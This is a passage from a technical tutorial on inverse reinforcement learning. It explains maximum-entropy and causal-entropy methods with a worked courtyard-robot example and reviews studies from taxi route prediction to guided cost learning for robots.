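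In the courtyard, the demonstrated counts are 3.1 minutes and 0.1 crossings per trip. With three routes, only one distribution has these averages: 10 per cent for the short route, 80 for the paved route and 10 for the detour. The entropy rule therefore makes no difference. Now suppose there were a fourth route, 4 minutes long and all on paving, that the user never took. Many distributions would then match, including the user's own 10, 80, 10 and 0 per cent, with the fourth route last, and also 10, 70, 0 and 20. The one with the highest entropy is 10, 73, 3 and 14 per cent. It gives the fourth route 14 per cent because neither minutes nor crossings explains why the user avoids a 4-minute route but sometimes takes a 5-minute one.

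The general solution comes from Lagrange multipliers. Let f(τ) be the feature counts of a trajectory and μ_E the demonstrated averages. Attach a list of multipliers w to the requirement Σ P(τ) f(τ) = μ_E and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(τ′))

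This is the noisily rational model, with w as the reward weights and Z as the partition function.

### Fitting the weights

The weights still have to make the averages match. Ziebart and colleagues find them by maximising the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations under the model. The average log probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w · μ_E − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z is Σ f(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z, which is the average of f(τ) under the model. So the gradient is

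∇L = μ_E − E[f(τ)]

or demonstrated feature counts minus expected feature counts. If the model spends more minutes per trip than the person does, the program lowers the weight on minutes. At the maximum the two sets of counts agree, so the random policy has the same guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's mixture. When actions have certain outcomes, L has no local peaks that could trap the search. The likelihood in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model can have several.

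In the courtyard, the weights start at zero, so each route has a probability of one third, and the expected values are 3.33 minutes and 0.33 crossings. The gradient is −0.23 for both features. After one step of size 1, both weights are −0.23. The expected time falls to 3.10 minutes, but the expected number of crossings rises to 0.38. The next step therefore hardly changes the weight on minutes and lowers the weight on crossings by 0.28.

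With only three routes, one can also solve for the weights directly. Let m be the weight on minutes and c the weight on crossings. The paved route must be 8 times as probable as the detour, so 3m − 5m = log 8 and m = −1.04. It must also be 8 times as probable as the short route, so 3m − (2m + c) = log 8 and c = −3.12. One lawn crossing therefore lowers the reward as much as three extra minutes. These weights make the ten trips about 99 times as probable as the zero reward does. In the second courtyard, the paving takes 6 minutes and the path over the lawn takes 2. A robot that maximises this reward crosses the lawn there, because the crossing saves four minutes and lowers the reward by only three minutes' worth.

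The penalty for crossing the lawn is estimated from very few trips. If the user had crossed the lawn twice and taken the paved route seven times, the penalty would be equivalent to only 2.3 minutes. If the user had taken the paved route on all ten trips, no finite weights would match the counts, because the likelihood would keep rising as the weights fell towards minus infinity.

Ziebart and colleagues cite a remedy that Dudík and Schapire had developed for maximum-entropy models in general. Letting the counts match within a tolerance is equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights' absolute values to the original fit, with the size of the penalty set by the tolerance. With ten paved trips and a tolerance of 0.1 minutes and 0.1 crossings, the solution is again 10, 80 and 10 per cent, with weights of −1.04 and −3.12. The tolerance needed for a given confidence grows only with the logarithm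 of the number of features.

### Counting visits with two passes

The gradient requires the expected feature counts. Computing them by listing every trajectory is impossible in a large problem, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, but two passes over the map give the same answer. Let Z(s) be the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from state s to the destination.

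1. In the backward pass, set Z to 1 at the destination. Working back from there, multiply the exponentiated reward of each action by the Z of the place it leads to, which gives Z(s, a). Add these up over the actions to get Z(s).
2. The probability of each action is π(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).
3. In the forward pass, start with a probability of 1 at the origin and pass it along the actions in these proportions, one time step after another.
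4. Add up each state's probabilities over all time steps to get its expected number of visits, multiply by the state's features, and sum.

Suppose that the paved route and the detour share their first minute, up to a corner. With the fitted weights, the backward pass gives

| From | Action | Exponentiated reward | Z of the next place | Z(s, a) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Straight to the door, 2 minutes | 0.1250 | 1 | 0.1250 | 89% |
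| Corner | Detour to the door, 4 minutes | 0.0156 | 1 | 0.0156 | 11% |
| Gate | Over the lawn to the door, 2 minutes | 0.0055 | 1 | 0.0055 | 10% |
| Gate | Along the paving to the corner, 1 minute | 0.3536 | 0.1406 | 0.0497 | 90% |

In the forward pass, 90 per cent of the probability reaches the corner. Of that share, 89 per cent goes straight on, so 80 per cent of all trips go straight on at the corner and 10 per cent of all trips take the detour. The expected counts are 3.1 minutes and 0.1 crossings, so the gradient is zero. The program handles each action once per time step, however many routes include it.

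Loops can make the total weight of all trips infinite, even though every minute lowers the reward. If the robot could circle back to the same spot in three different ways, each taking a minute, every extra round would multiply the total weight by 3 × 0.35, or about 1.05, so the sum over ever longer trips would grow without limit. Ziebart and colleagues note that this cannot happen at the best-fitting reward weights if all the demonstrations end after a finite number of steps. Their program also cuts trips off at a large fixed length.

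### Label bias

Ramachandran and Amir's model is action-based, meaning that it applies the exponential formula at each junction separately rather than to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three paths from A to B that all have the same reward. Paths 1 and 2 share a first stretch and then split, while path 3 leaves A on its own. Maximum entropy gives each path a probability of one third. In the action-based model the two exits from A are equally good, so path 3 gets 50 per cent and paths 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. On the return trip the junctions come in a different order, so the action-based probabilities change.

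Researchers who label sequences of words had met this effect before and called it label bias. A path loses probability at every junction where other good paths branch off, even if its total reward matches that of a path without junctions, so the best path may not be the most probable. Suppose a gate has two exits. One leads to a single path with a reward of −3.1, and the other to a plaza with three paths of −3 each. The action-based model gives the single path 47.5 per cent and each plaza path 17.5 per cent. Maximum entropy gives the single path 23 per cent and each plaza path 26 per cent.

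People do not necessarily choose each path a third of the time, however. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a flower bed they pass, many people would see two options and take path 3 about half the time. The maximum-entropy model gives a part of the map more total probability because it contains many similar paths.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars recorded GPS positions for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. A program matched the positions to a road map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. The segments served as the states. The program then split the recordings into about 13,000 trips wherever a car had stopped for long enough. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy.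 They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

Each road segment had features for its type, speed and number of lanes, and each transition had one for the kind of turn, giving 22 feature counts per path. The researchers assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way wherever they are going, so they learned a single set of weights from all the trips. To save time, they summed over a limited class of reasonably good paths instead of all paths.

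Every model predicted the route from the trip's origin and destination. The researchers measured the share of the distance on which the prediction matched the actual route, the share of trips with at least a 90 per cent match, and, for the models that provide it, the average log probability of the actual routes.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
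| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based model, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest path under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others on every measure. Based on the difference in log probability, it made a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable as the action-based model did. Its route predictions, though, were only 1 to 2 percentage points better than the optimal path under the action-based weights, compared with 6 to 10 points better than the fastest route. Most of the improvement over fastest-route planning therefore came from learning road weights from drivers, and the choice of probability model added less.

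The model still missed nearly half the trips by the 90 per cent measure. A model based only on road features probably cannot predict some of the variation. The companion paper reports a survey of 21 students, who chose among seven routes between two familiar places. No more than 8 students favoured the same route in any situation, and only 6 chose the same route regardless of the time of day and the weather.

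Ziebart and colleagues therefore added context to the model: the time of day, the day of the week, and live reports of accidents, congestion and closures. They also gave every road segment its own feature and penalised large weights on these features. Trained on 80 per cent of the trips, the extended model matched 82.6 per cent of the distance and 61.0 per cent of the trips, compared with 72.5 and 44.0 per cent for fastest-time routing on the same test. The larger share of training data may explain part of the gain over the earlier figures. At 55,725 intersections with more than one way to go, the model predicted the driver's next move correctly 93.2 per cent of the time with the context and 91.0 per cent without it. The best model based on how often drivers had previously turned each way was correct 86.2 per cent of the time.

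### Predicting destinations

A model that gives probabilities to routes can also work backwards from the start of a trip to where the driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination, given that the driver has gone from A to B along a certain path, is proportional to

P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination)

where Z(A → destination) is the sum of exponentiated rewards over all the ways there from A. The reward of the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The fraction is small if going through B is a poor way to get from A to the destination.

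Suppose the user in the courtyard might be driving the robot to either the door or a shed. The shed is 4 minutes from the gate by way of the corner, or 2 minutes in the other direction. The user drives to the corner. Under the fitted weights, someone heading for the door would do this with a probability of 90 per cent, and someone heading for the shed with a probability of 11 per cent. If both destinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user is heading for the door is now 89 per cent.

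Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 1,881 taxi trips without giving the program the fraction of the trip completed. After a tenth of the trip, the predicted destination was on average 6.7 kilometres from the true one, compared with 7.7 for the best version of Predestination, a system that assumes drivers take efficient routes through a grid of cells. Predestination was slightly more accurate between 60 and 80 per cent of the way, but after 90 per cent its error was 3.7 kilometres and the program's was 3.1. Taxi drivers go to many more places than most people do, which makes their destinations harder to predict.

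### When actions have random outcomes

On a road map, a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. A robot on wet grass may not end up where it was heading, and the exponential formula then needs the transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues began with an exact description. Imagine that chance settles in advance the outcome of every action in every state. For each such draw, the formula for certain outcomes applies, and the full distribution is the average over all the draws. The number of draws is enormous, and each has its own partition function. They therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for all draws, which gives

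P(τ) ≈ exp(w · f(τ)) / Z × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where Π multiplies the transition probabilities along the trajectory.

The approximation fails when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose the courtyard has a side gate that is locked half the time, and the robot cannot tell until it gets there. The trip takes 2 minutes if the gate is open and 10 if it is locked, or 6 on average, while the paved route takes 3. The reward is −1 per minute. The formula gives the side gate a total weight of 0.5e⁻² + 0.5e⁻¹⁰ = 0.068 and the paved route e⁻³ = 0.050, so it predicts that the user will choose the side gate 58 per cent of the time, although that route takes twice as long on average. The good outcome dominates because the formula exponentiates rewards before averaging them. In the resulting distribution, the gate is open on 99.97 per cent of the trips to it. No weight on minutes brings the probability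 of choosing the side gate below 42 per cent, so the method cannot fit the behaviour of a user who sensibly avoids it.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, identified the cause. Under the approximation, the value of an action is

log Σ exp(V(s′) + log P(s′ | s, a))

with V(s′) the value of the next state. This would be right for a person who could choose the next state by "paying" the logarithm of its probability. For the open gate the payment is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the trip is worth −2.69, which is better than the paved route's −3.

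### Maximum causal entropy

A person choosing an action knows what has happened so far but not how later chances will turn out. Ordinary entropy, conditioned on the whole sequence of states, ignores this limit. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty in each action given only the states up to that moment and the earlier actions, and adds this up over time:

H(A ‖ S) = Σ E[−log P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

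Ziebart and colleagues maximise it under the same requirement that the feature counts match, with the transition probabilities fixed at their true values. The solution has a recursive form:

Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line sums over next states, and the second sums over actions. The probabilities of the person's choices keep the exponential form, while the recursion takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes. If the second line took the largest Q instead of the logarithm of the sum, the recursion would be the Bellman equation for the best policy, so researchers often call V a soft value. When every action has only one possible outcome, the average has a single term and the recursion gives the same probabilities as the 2008 method.

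For the side gate, Q is now −6, against −3 for the paved route. Its probability falls to 5 per cent.

The weights are fitted with the same gradient, demonstrated minus expected feature counts, and every local maximum is still a global maximum. Ziebart and colleagues also proved a guarantee for prediction. Let a predictor's loss be the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each action. Across all behaviours with the demonstrated feature counts, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss of any predictor. The guarantee requires the true transition probabilities and feature counts, but a robot usually has only estimates of both.

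*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, an earlier paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, came close to this recursion by moving the average over next states inside the exponential. As printed, its formula averages Z instead of the logarithm of Z, so it does not reduce to the original method when outcomes are certain. The paper also applied the maximum-entropy approach to a day of activities reported by each of 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. Encoding one person's day in 18 kinds of activity took 118.3 bits with the maximum-entropy model, 122.6 with a simple model of which activity follows which, and 1,200.9 with all activities treated as equally likely.

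The 2010 experiments used simulated demonstrators. In one, Ziebart and colleagues took a controller that keeps a simulated helicopter hovering, added noise to its actions and recorded five trajectories of 100 steps. A controller designed for the learned cost did at least as well as the noisy demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function makes such demonstrations optimal.

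Another experiment compared causal entropy with the older treatment of chance. Three agents moved on a four-by-four grid, each liking or disliking sharing a square with each of the others, and their moves succeeded only with a certain probability. From five recorded trajectories per setting, the program had to predict the agents' actions in a sixth. Causal entropy gave consistently better predictions. Under some optimal policies, an evader helped its pursuer corner another evader that the pursuer liked better. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, later applied the principle to computing equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

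The large-scale evidence from human behaviour comes from road networks, where outcomes are nearly certain and the two versions agree. The case for causal entropy over the earlier formula therefore rests on the argument about chance and on simulations.

### The control problem that the method inverts

The 2008 method fits a probability distribution, but its paper does not specify a control problem whose solution would be that distribution. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) gives one. In a linearly solvable Markov decision process, each state has a cost q(s), and passive dynamics p(s′ | s) describe how the system moves without control. The controller may replace these with any probabilities π(s′ | s) that assign zero probability to moves impossible under p. The change adds a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/p)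 under π, which is zero if the controller changes nothing.

Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from s, and let z(s) = exp(−v(s)). For a task that ends at a destination, the Bellman equation becomes

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, hence the name, and has the same form as the backward pass. Under the best control, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the passive dynamics times exp(−total state cost). If the passive dynamics are uniform, this is the maximum-entropy formula. The 2008 method therefore infers the costs of someone who solves this control problem exactly.

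If the choice of route is a single decision and the passive behaviour is to take each of the three routes equally often, always taking the paved route gives a reward of −3.12 under the fitted weights. Subtracting a penalty of log 3 = 1.10 for departing from the passive behaviour leaves a total of −4.22. Choosing the routes with probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent gives a reward of −3.54 and a penalty of only 0.46, for a total of −4.00, which is the highest possible. The same ten trips can therefore come from a person who makes errors or from one who is reluctant to take the same route every time. The difference matters for a robot, which should correct errors but might do well to share that reluctance.

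Because the controller can choose the next state's probabilities directly, it can also make lucky outcomes more likely, as the user of the side gate did under the 2008 formula. Uniform passive dynamics also fit few physical machines. A walking robot's leg, for example, swings by itself, and good controllers use that swing.

Dvijotham and Todorov used the structure to speed up the inverse problem. In this class of problems a policy determines its value function and its state costs uniquely, so the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found disappears, at the price of assuming the form of the control cost. Their algorithm, OptV, fits v to the observed transitions and then reads off the costs from

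q(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′))

OptV never solves the forward problem. On grids with obstacles it produced the same result as maximum entropy about 20 times faster. The demonstrator in this test solved an ordinary Markov decision process, so OptV's assumptions were slightly wrong. The cost of its policy was 6 per cent higher than that of the best policy on a grid of size 9, and 0.3 per cent higher on one of size 40. The test gave all methods the exact visit frequencies, which is equivalent to unlimited data. When data are limited, OptV needs features that describe the value function. These are harder to design than features of costs, because the value of a place depends on the whole route from there to the goal.

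### Errors in the published algorithms

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) checks whether published programs correctly fit the 2008 model for random outcomes. It first replaces the model's heuristic derivation. Let q(τ) be the product of the transition probabilities along a trajectory τ. Among all distributions with the demonstrated feature counts, the one closest to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence is proportional to q(τ) exp(w · f(τ)), which is the 2008 formula. The new derivation does not assume that randomness has little effect, but because the formula is the same, it still overrates the side gate.

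They then proved that the 2008 algorithm and a 2010 revision of it compute the wrong expected counts. Their counterexample uses an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The algorithms' forward pass gives every state the same number of visits whatever the reward is, while the formula gives more visits to states with a higher reward. The gradient of the likelihood requires the counts of the distribution being fitted, but the published passes mix that distribution's policy with the real transitions. Equal counts would be correct for a real robot in this environment, since its actions have no effect. One of the original researchers confirmed to Snoswell and colleagues that the algorithms are approximate. Most implementations available online had followed these algorithms.

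The forward pass printed in 2008 also swaps the two states in the transition probability, a simpler error that makes probability flow against the direction of travel. Applied literally to the courtyard, it would never send the robot to the corner.

For each state and time step, the exact method of Snoswell and colleagues computes the total weight of all partial trajectories that arrive there and the total weight of all the ways to continue. The product of these two totals, divided by Z, is the probability of being in that state at that time. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* had already published a version of this for roads, where each action has only one possible outcome. Snoswell and colleagues extended it to random transitions, discounting and demonstrations of different lengths. When lengths differ, the computing time grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length. To reduce this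 to proportional growth, they added a waiting state where finished demonstrations stay with zero reward until all have the same length. This made the program about 10 times faster on a 16-state grid and about 100 times faster on a 64-state grid.

They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a 16-square frozen lake and often slips sideways. For each learned reward, they computed the best policy and added up the value it lost in every state compared with the truly best policy. With 50 demonstrations, the average loss was 55.2 for the exact method, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for its revision. The 2008 algorithm's loss was the same in all 50 repetitions, which suggests its answer hardly depended on the demonstrations.

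A second comparison used taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, with 292,604 road segments, 13,551 training trips and 5,808 test trips. The exact method predicted routes better than always taking the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than the shortest path, about as badly as random weights. The approximation for random transitions cannot be the reason, because outcomes on this road map are certain. The reversed transition probabilities may be the reason. The Pittsburgh researchers' own program presumably did not contain them, since it beat fastest-time routing on a similar task.

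## Learning rewards on physical robots, 2007 to 2016

To fit maximum-entropy weights, a program has to sweep over every action on the map. A computer can do this for Pittsburgh's road network, which has 900,000 transitions. But the state of a robot arm with seven joints contains 14 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each number into only ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ states, and the program would have to sweep through them again after every change to the reward, because each new reward is a new forward problem. The sweeps also need the transition probabilities. A road map supplies them, but nobody has a table of them for a robot arm tipping a cup of almonds.

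A robot without a model can solve the forward problem by trial and error, but then every reward update takes time on the robot. If learning a controller for one reward took 100 half-minute trials, and the reward needed 100 updates, the robot would run for more than 80 hours.

### Terrain costs and an aerobatic helicopter

Robots that drive outdoors largely avoided these difficulties, because a separate controller handles the steering and the forward problem is only a search for the lowest-cost path across a map. In every round, the boosted version of maximum margin planning by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues runs this search, then trains a small classifier to distinguish places on the planner's path from places on the teacher's. It adds the classifier's output to the cost function as a new feature. If the teacher drives through grass and over rocks but avoids rocks hidden in grass, a classifier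 can detect the combination, while a weighted sum of "grass" and "rocks" would penalise each separately. Legged robots can plan their footholds in the same way. Engineers still had to supply the terrain maps and the basic measurements.

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) worked with a radio-controlled helicopter 1.4 metres long. For flips and rolls, they fitted a model of its accelerations to five minutes of data from a human pilot's flights. Their optimiser treats the dynamics as linear around the current trajectory, solves that simpler problem exactly, and repeats. When a controller failed on the real helicopter, they used data from the test flight to improve the model, and they never needed more than three rounds.

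The reward had 24 features: squared deviations from the target state, squared control inputs, squared changes in the inputs from one time step to the next, and squared running totals of the deviations. To set their weights, the team recorded a pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm. Its rounds often produced weights that were unsafe to fly. The paper gives no reason, but a likely one is that each round's weights only correct the current mixture of policies, as when the first round in the courtyard rewarded crossing the lawn. Using such weights for a few rounds is harmless in a simulator but could crash a real helicopter.

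The team therefore kept the idea but adjusted the reward weights by hand. They compared the controller's flight with the pilot's, looked for the features that differed most, and raised or lowered the weights on those features. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights in the simulator. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it never did under the pilot, so they increased the penalty on changes in the control inputs, which gave the final controller. The helicopter performed flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel, a manoeuvre in which it flies sideways in a circle at a steep pitch. In a funnel with the tail towards the centre, its position error was 1.5 metres over twelve circuits, whereas expert pilots can keep that up for one or two.

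Dvijotham and Todorov gave a different account, in which the team tried apprenticeship learning, "eventually gave up" and recorded reference trajectories from human pilots instead. They took this as a warning that inverse methods must avoid solving the forward problem. The team's own papers support only part of this account. The 2006 paper reports trouble with unsafe weights, not with the computation needed to solve the forward problem, and its conclusion still lists apprenticeship learning among the ways to determine the reward.

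The team later stopped inferring reward weights. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), they chose a reward that penalises deviation from a target trajectory, and found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well. They inferred the target from a pilot's demonstrations, keeping about five good attempts out of about ten at each manoeuvre. Their algorithm treats each attempt as a noisy, unevenly timed copy of one intended trajectory, and estimates that trajectory and the timing together. Averaging the attempts would not work, because they run at different speeds and the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. The method taught the helicopters new manoeuvres in under an hour, but each target trajectory covers only one manoeuvre.

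### Reweighting sampled trajectories

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) introduced a method that doesn't need transition probabilities or require solving the forward problem repeatedly. The robot performs one set of trajectories, for example with random actions, and the program reuses them for every candidate reward.

Let Q be the distribution over trajectories that some baseline policy produces. The method looks for the distribution P that is closest to Q in Kullback–Leibler divergence (also called relative entropy) and whose feature counts match the demonstrator's within a tolerance. The tolerance shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The solution is the 2008 formula with Q(τ) in place of the product of transition probabilities:

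P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z

Q(τ) is a product of two parts: D(τ), the transition probabilities along the trajectory, and U(τ), the baseline policy's probabilities for the actions. If the robot collected its samples with a policy π, each trajectory turned up with probability D(τ)π(τ). To correct for this, the program gives each sample an importance weight, the ratio between the probability it should have (up to the constant Z) and the probability with which it turned up:

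D(τ) U(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / (D(τ) π(τ)) = exp(w · f(τ)) × U(τ) / π(τ)

The unknown D(τ) cancels. The gradient is again the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected feature counts, with a small correction for the tolerance. The expected counts are now estimated as a weighted average over the samples.

Suppose the robot tries the side gate, which is locked half the time, ten times and finds it open five times. It also takes the paved route ten times. With a reward of −1 per minute, each trip through the open gate has a weight of e⁻² = 0.135, each trip to the locked gate has a weight near zero, and each paved trip has a weight of e⁻³ = 0.050. The side gate's share of the total weight is 58 per cent. The method works without being told how often the gate is locked, but it gives the same wrong answer as the 2008 formula.

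Boularias and colleagues tested their relative entropy method in three simulations. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, ten demonstrations were enough for both their method and a maximum-entropy method that learned the transition probabilities from samples. The maximum-entropy method's task was easy because it was given the possible next states and only had to estimate how often actions succeed. On a 50 by 50 grid with random starting points, it learned a poor model of the transitions and missed the large reward at the goal. The relative entropy method found a reward similar to the true one from ten random trajectories.

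The third test was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in the cup. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human attempts by motion capture, used 10 of them as demonstrations, and started the policy search from slightly spoiled versions of the other 7. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a catch every time, while a model-free version of maximum margin planning needed more samples. Much of this success came from the choice of features. There were 29, each repeated over 10 time windows to make 290, and one of the 29 was "the ball is in the cup". A large positive weight on that feature alone would nearly define the task.

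The samples come from a fixed policy, and a reward can be fitted well only if some of them resemble good behaviour. For example, a robot arm that moves its seven joints at random for five seconds will hardly ever slot a plate into a rack.

### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replaced the sum over all trajectories with an approximation around the demonstrated one. Let u be the list of all the actions in a demonstration and r(u) its total reward. Near u, they approximate the reward by its slope g and its curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives. The partition function then becomes the area under a bell curve, which has a formula, and the log probability of the demonstration is

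½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action values in the list. Near a peak H is negative, so the first term lowers the probability of any reward under which a small change in the actions would have been an improvement. The second term favours rewards with a sharp peak at the demonstration.

Suppose the user drives the robot past a flower bed several times, and the reward for passing at x metres is −a(x − 1)², which peaks at 1 metre. If the passes typically deviate from 1 metre by s metres, the most probable a is 1/(2s²). The inferred penalty for straying from 1 metre is therefore larger when the user keeps the distance more consistently, with a = 12.5 for a typical deviation of 20 centimetres and a = 50 for 10 centimetres.

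Because the method only compares a demonstration with its close neighbours, the demonstration doesn't have to be the best one overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is too long. But the method also learns nothing from a good choice of route, so the user's choice to go round the lawn rather than across it doesn't affect the calculation for the flower bed.

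The computation needs no forward solver, but it does need a function that gives the next state exactly, without chance, and features that change smoothly. If the starting weights put a demonstration in a valley of the reward instead of on a peak, the formula is undefined. The program therefore adds an artificial feature that makes every demonstration a peak, and gradually reduces its weight to zero. (One equation in the published paper, for how states depend on actions, has the wrong indices, and Levine and Koltun print the correction on the project's web page.)

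In a simulated navigation task, Levine and Koltun compared their local method with maximum entropy on a discretised map and with Dvijotham and Todorov's OptV. When the demonstrations were only locally optimal, the local method still converged to the right policy, but maximum entropy did not, however many examples it received. On a simulated arm, maximum entropy became intractable beyond two links. As the arm grew from two links to eight, the local method's computing time increased moderately and the quality of its rewards stayed about the same.

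The test with human drivers used sixteen 13-second examples from a simulator with continuous gas, brakes and steering. For an aggressive driver, driving based on the learned reward averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour, compared with 158.2 in demonstrations held back for the test. The match was less close for a tailgater, with averages of 97.5 for the learned reward and 115.3 for the demonstrations. The features were speed, position in the lane and smooth measures of closeness to the other cars, so a person had already chosen which aspects of driving the reward could depend on.

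### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Levine and Koltun also ran a test on the simulated arm in which they gave the program only the position of the arm's tip. The true reward had a peak in the middle and four pits around it. No weighted sum of the tip's coordinates can express that shape, and only a nonlinear version of their method learned it. That version used a representation from *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011).

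A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which similar inputs probably have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel defines similarity. In the 2011 method, the similarity of two states is

β exp(−½ Σ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

where xₖ and x′ₖ are the two states' values of feature k, β sets the overall scale, and λₖ determines how much a difference in that feature matters. A feature whose λ is zero has no influence, so fitting the λs selects the relevant features. The program learns the rewards at a set of chosen points, usually the states that the demonstrator visited, and interpolates everywhere else.

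For example, suppose the user minds crossing the lawn only when it is damp. The single feature is dampness, with β = 1 and λ = 4, and the learned reward for a crossing is 0 at dampness 0 and −3 at dampness 1. Interpolation gives −1.6 at dampness 0.5. At dampness 3, when the lawn is flooded, it gives about 0, as if the lawn were dry, because the interpolated reward returns to zero far from the data.

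Ordinary regression with Gaussian processes fits observed outputs, but nobody observes rewards, so the program could shrink all the rewards to zero and treat all the points as identical. Levine and colleagues prevent this by assuming some noise in the features and penalising points whose rewards determine each other. In a highway simulation where people drove fast but slowed down near police cars, the method correctly penalised speeding near the police, a relationship that earlier methods did not capture. On grids of coloured objects where only two colours mattered, irrelevant colours harmed its results less than those of the alternatives. The method still needed the transition probabilities and a complete forward pass for every candidate reward.

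*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) instead used a neural network that takes a state's features and outputs its reward. The error signal for each state is the difference between the demonstrated and the expected number of visits, which comes from the maximum-entropy method. Backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, passes this signal back through the network. In the courtyard, the first gradient of −0.23 for lawn crossings becomes the error signal at the lawn, and it lowers the output there and at every place the network treats as similar. The 2008 method is the special case of a network with a single linear output.

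In one grid world, each cell was blue or red. The reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in a state's neighbourhood were blue, and negative if exactly five were. The network learned this, but the Gaussian process did poorly because its kernel treats four and five blue cells as similar even though their rewards are opposite. On the coloured-object grids, the Gaussian process did well with fewer demonstrations, and the network caught up when given more. A version of the network with wider filters worked from the raw map without hand-made spatial features, but needed even more demonstrations. All the demonstrations were synthetic. The network removed the need for a good set of features, but training still had to solve the forward problem at every step using known transition probabilities, which is an obstacle for an arm or a helicopter.

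### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, combined a neural-network reward with sampled trajectories, and improved the sampling policy as the reward improved. They work with costs, so that the probability of a trajectory is exp(−c(τ)) / Z, where c is the network's total cost for it. Training minimises the negative log likelihood of the N demonstrations, with Z estimated from M sampled trajectories:

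L = (1/N) Σ c(τᵢ) + log [ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ) ]

The first sum is over demonstrations and the second is over samples, and q(τⱼ) is the probability density of sample j under the robot's controller. A gradient step lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, mostly those that have a low cost but that the controller was unlikely to produce.

The estimate of Z depends heavily on the sampling distribution q. Under the owner's invented weights, the true Z for the three routes is 0.075. If the robot takes the detour 98 per cent of the time and each of the other routes 1 per cent, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten trips will all be detours. The estimate of Z is then 0.0067 / 0.98 = 0.0069, which gives the paved route a probability of more than 700 per cent. If the robot instead takes the routes with the model's own probabilities of 24, 67 and 9 per cent,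 exp(−c)/q is 0.075 for every route, and a single trip gives the exact answer. The best sampling distribution is therefore the one the cost defines, and a policy trained on that cost can approximate it.

The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller on the robot and add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
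3. Update the cost network using the demonstrations and all the samples.
4. Improve the controller a little for the new cost, and go back to step 2.

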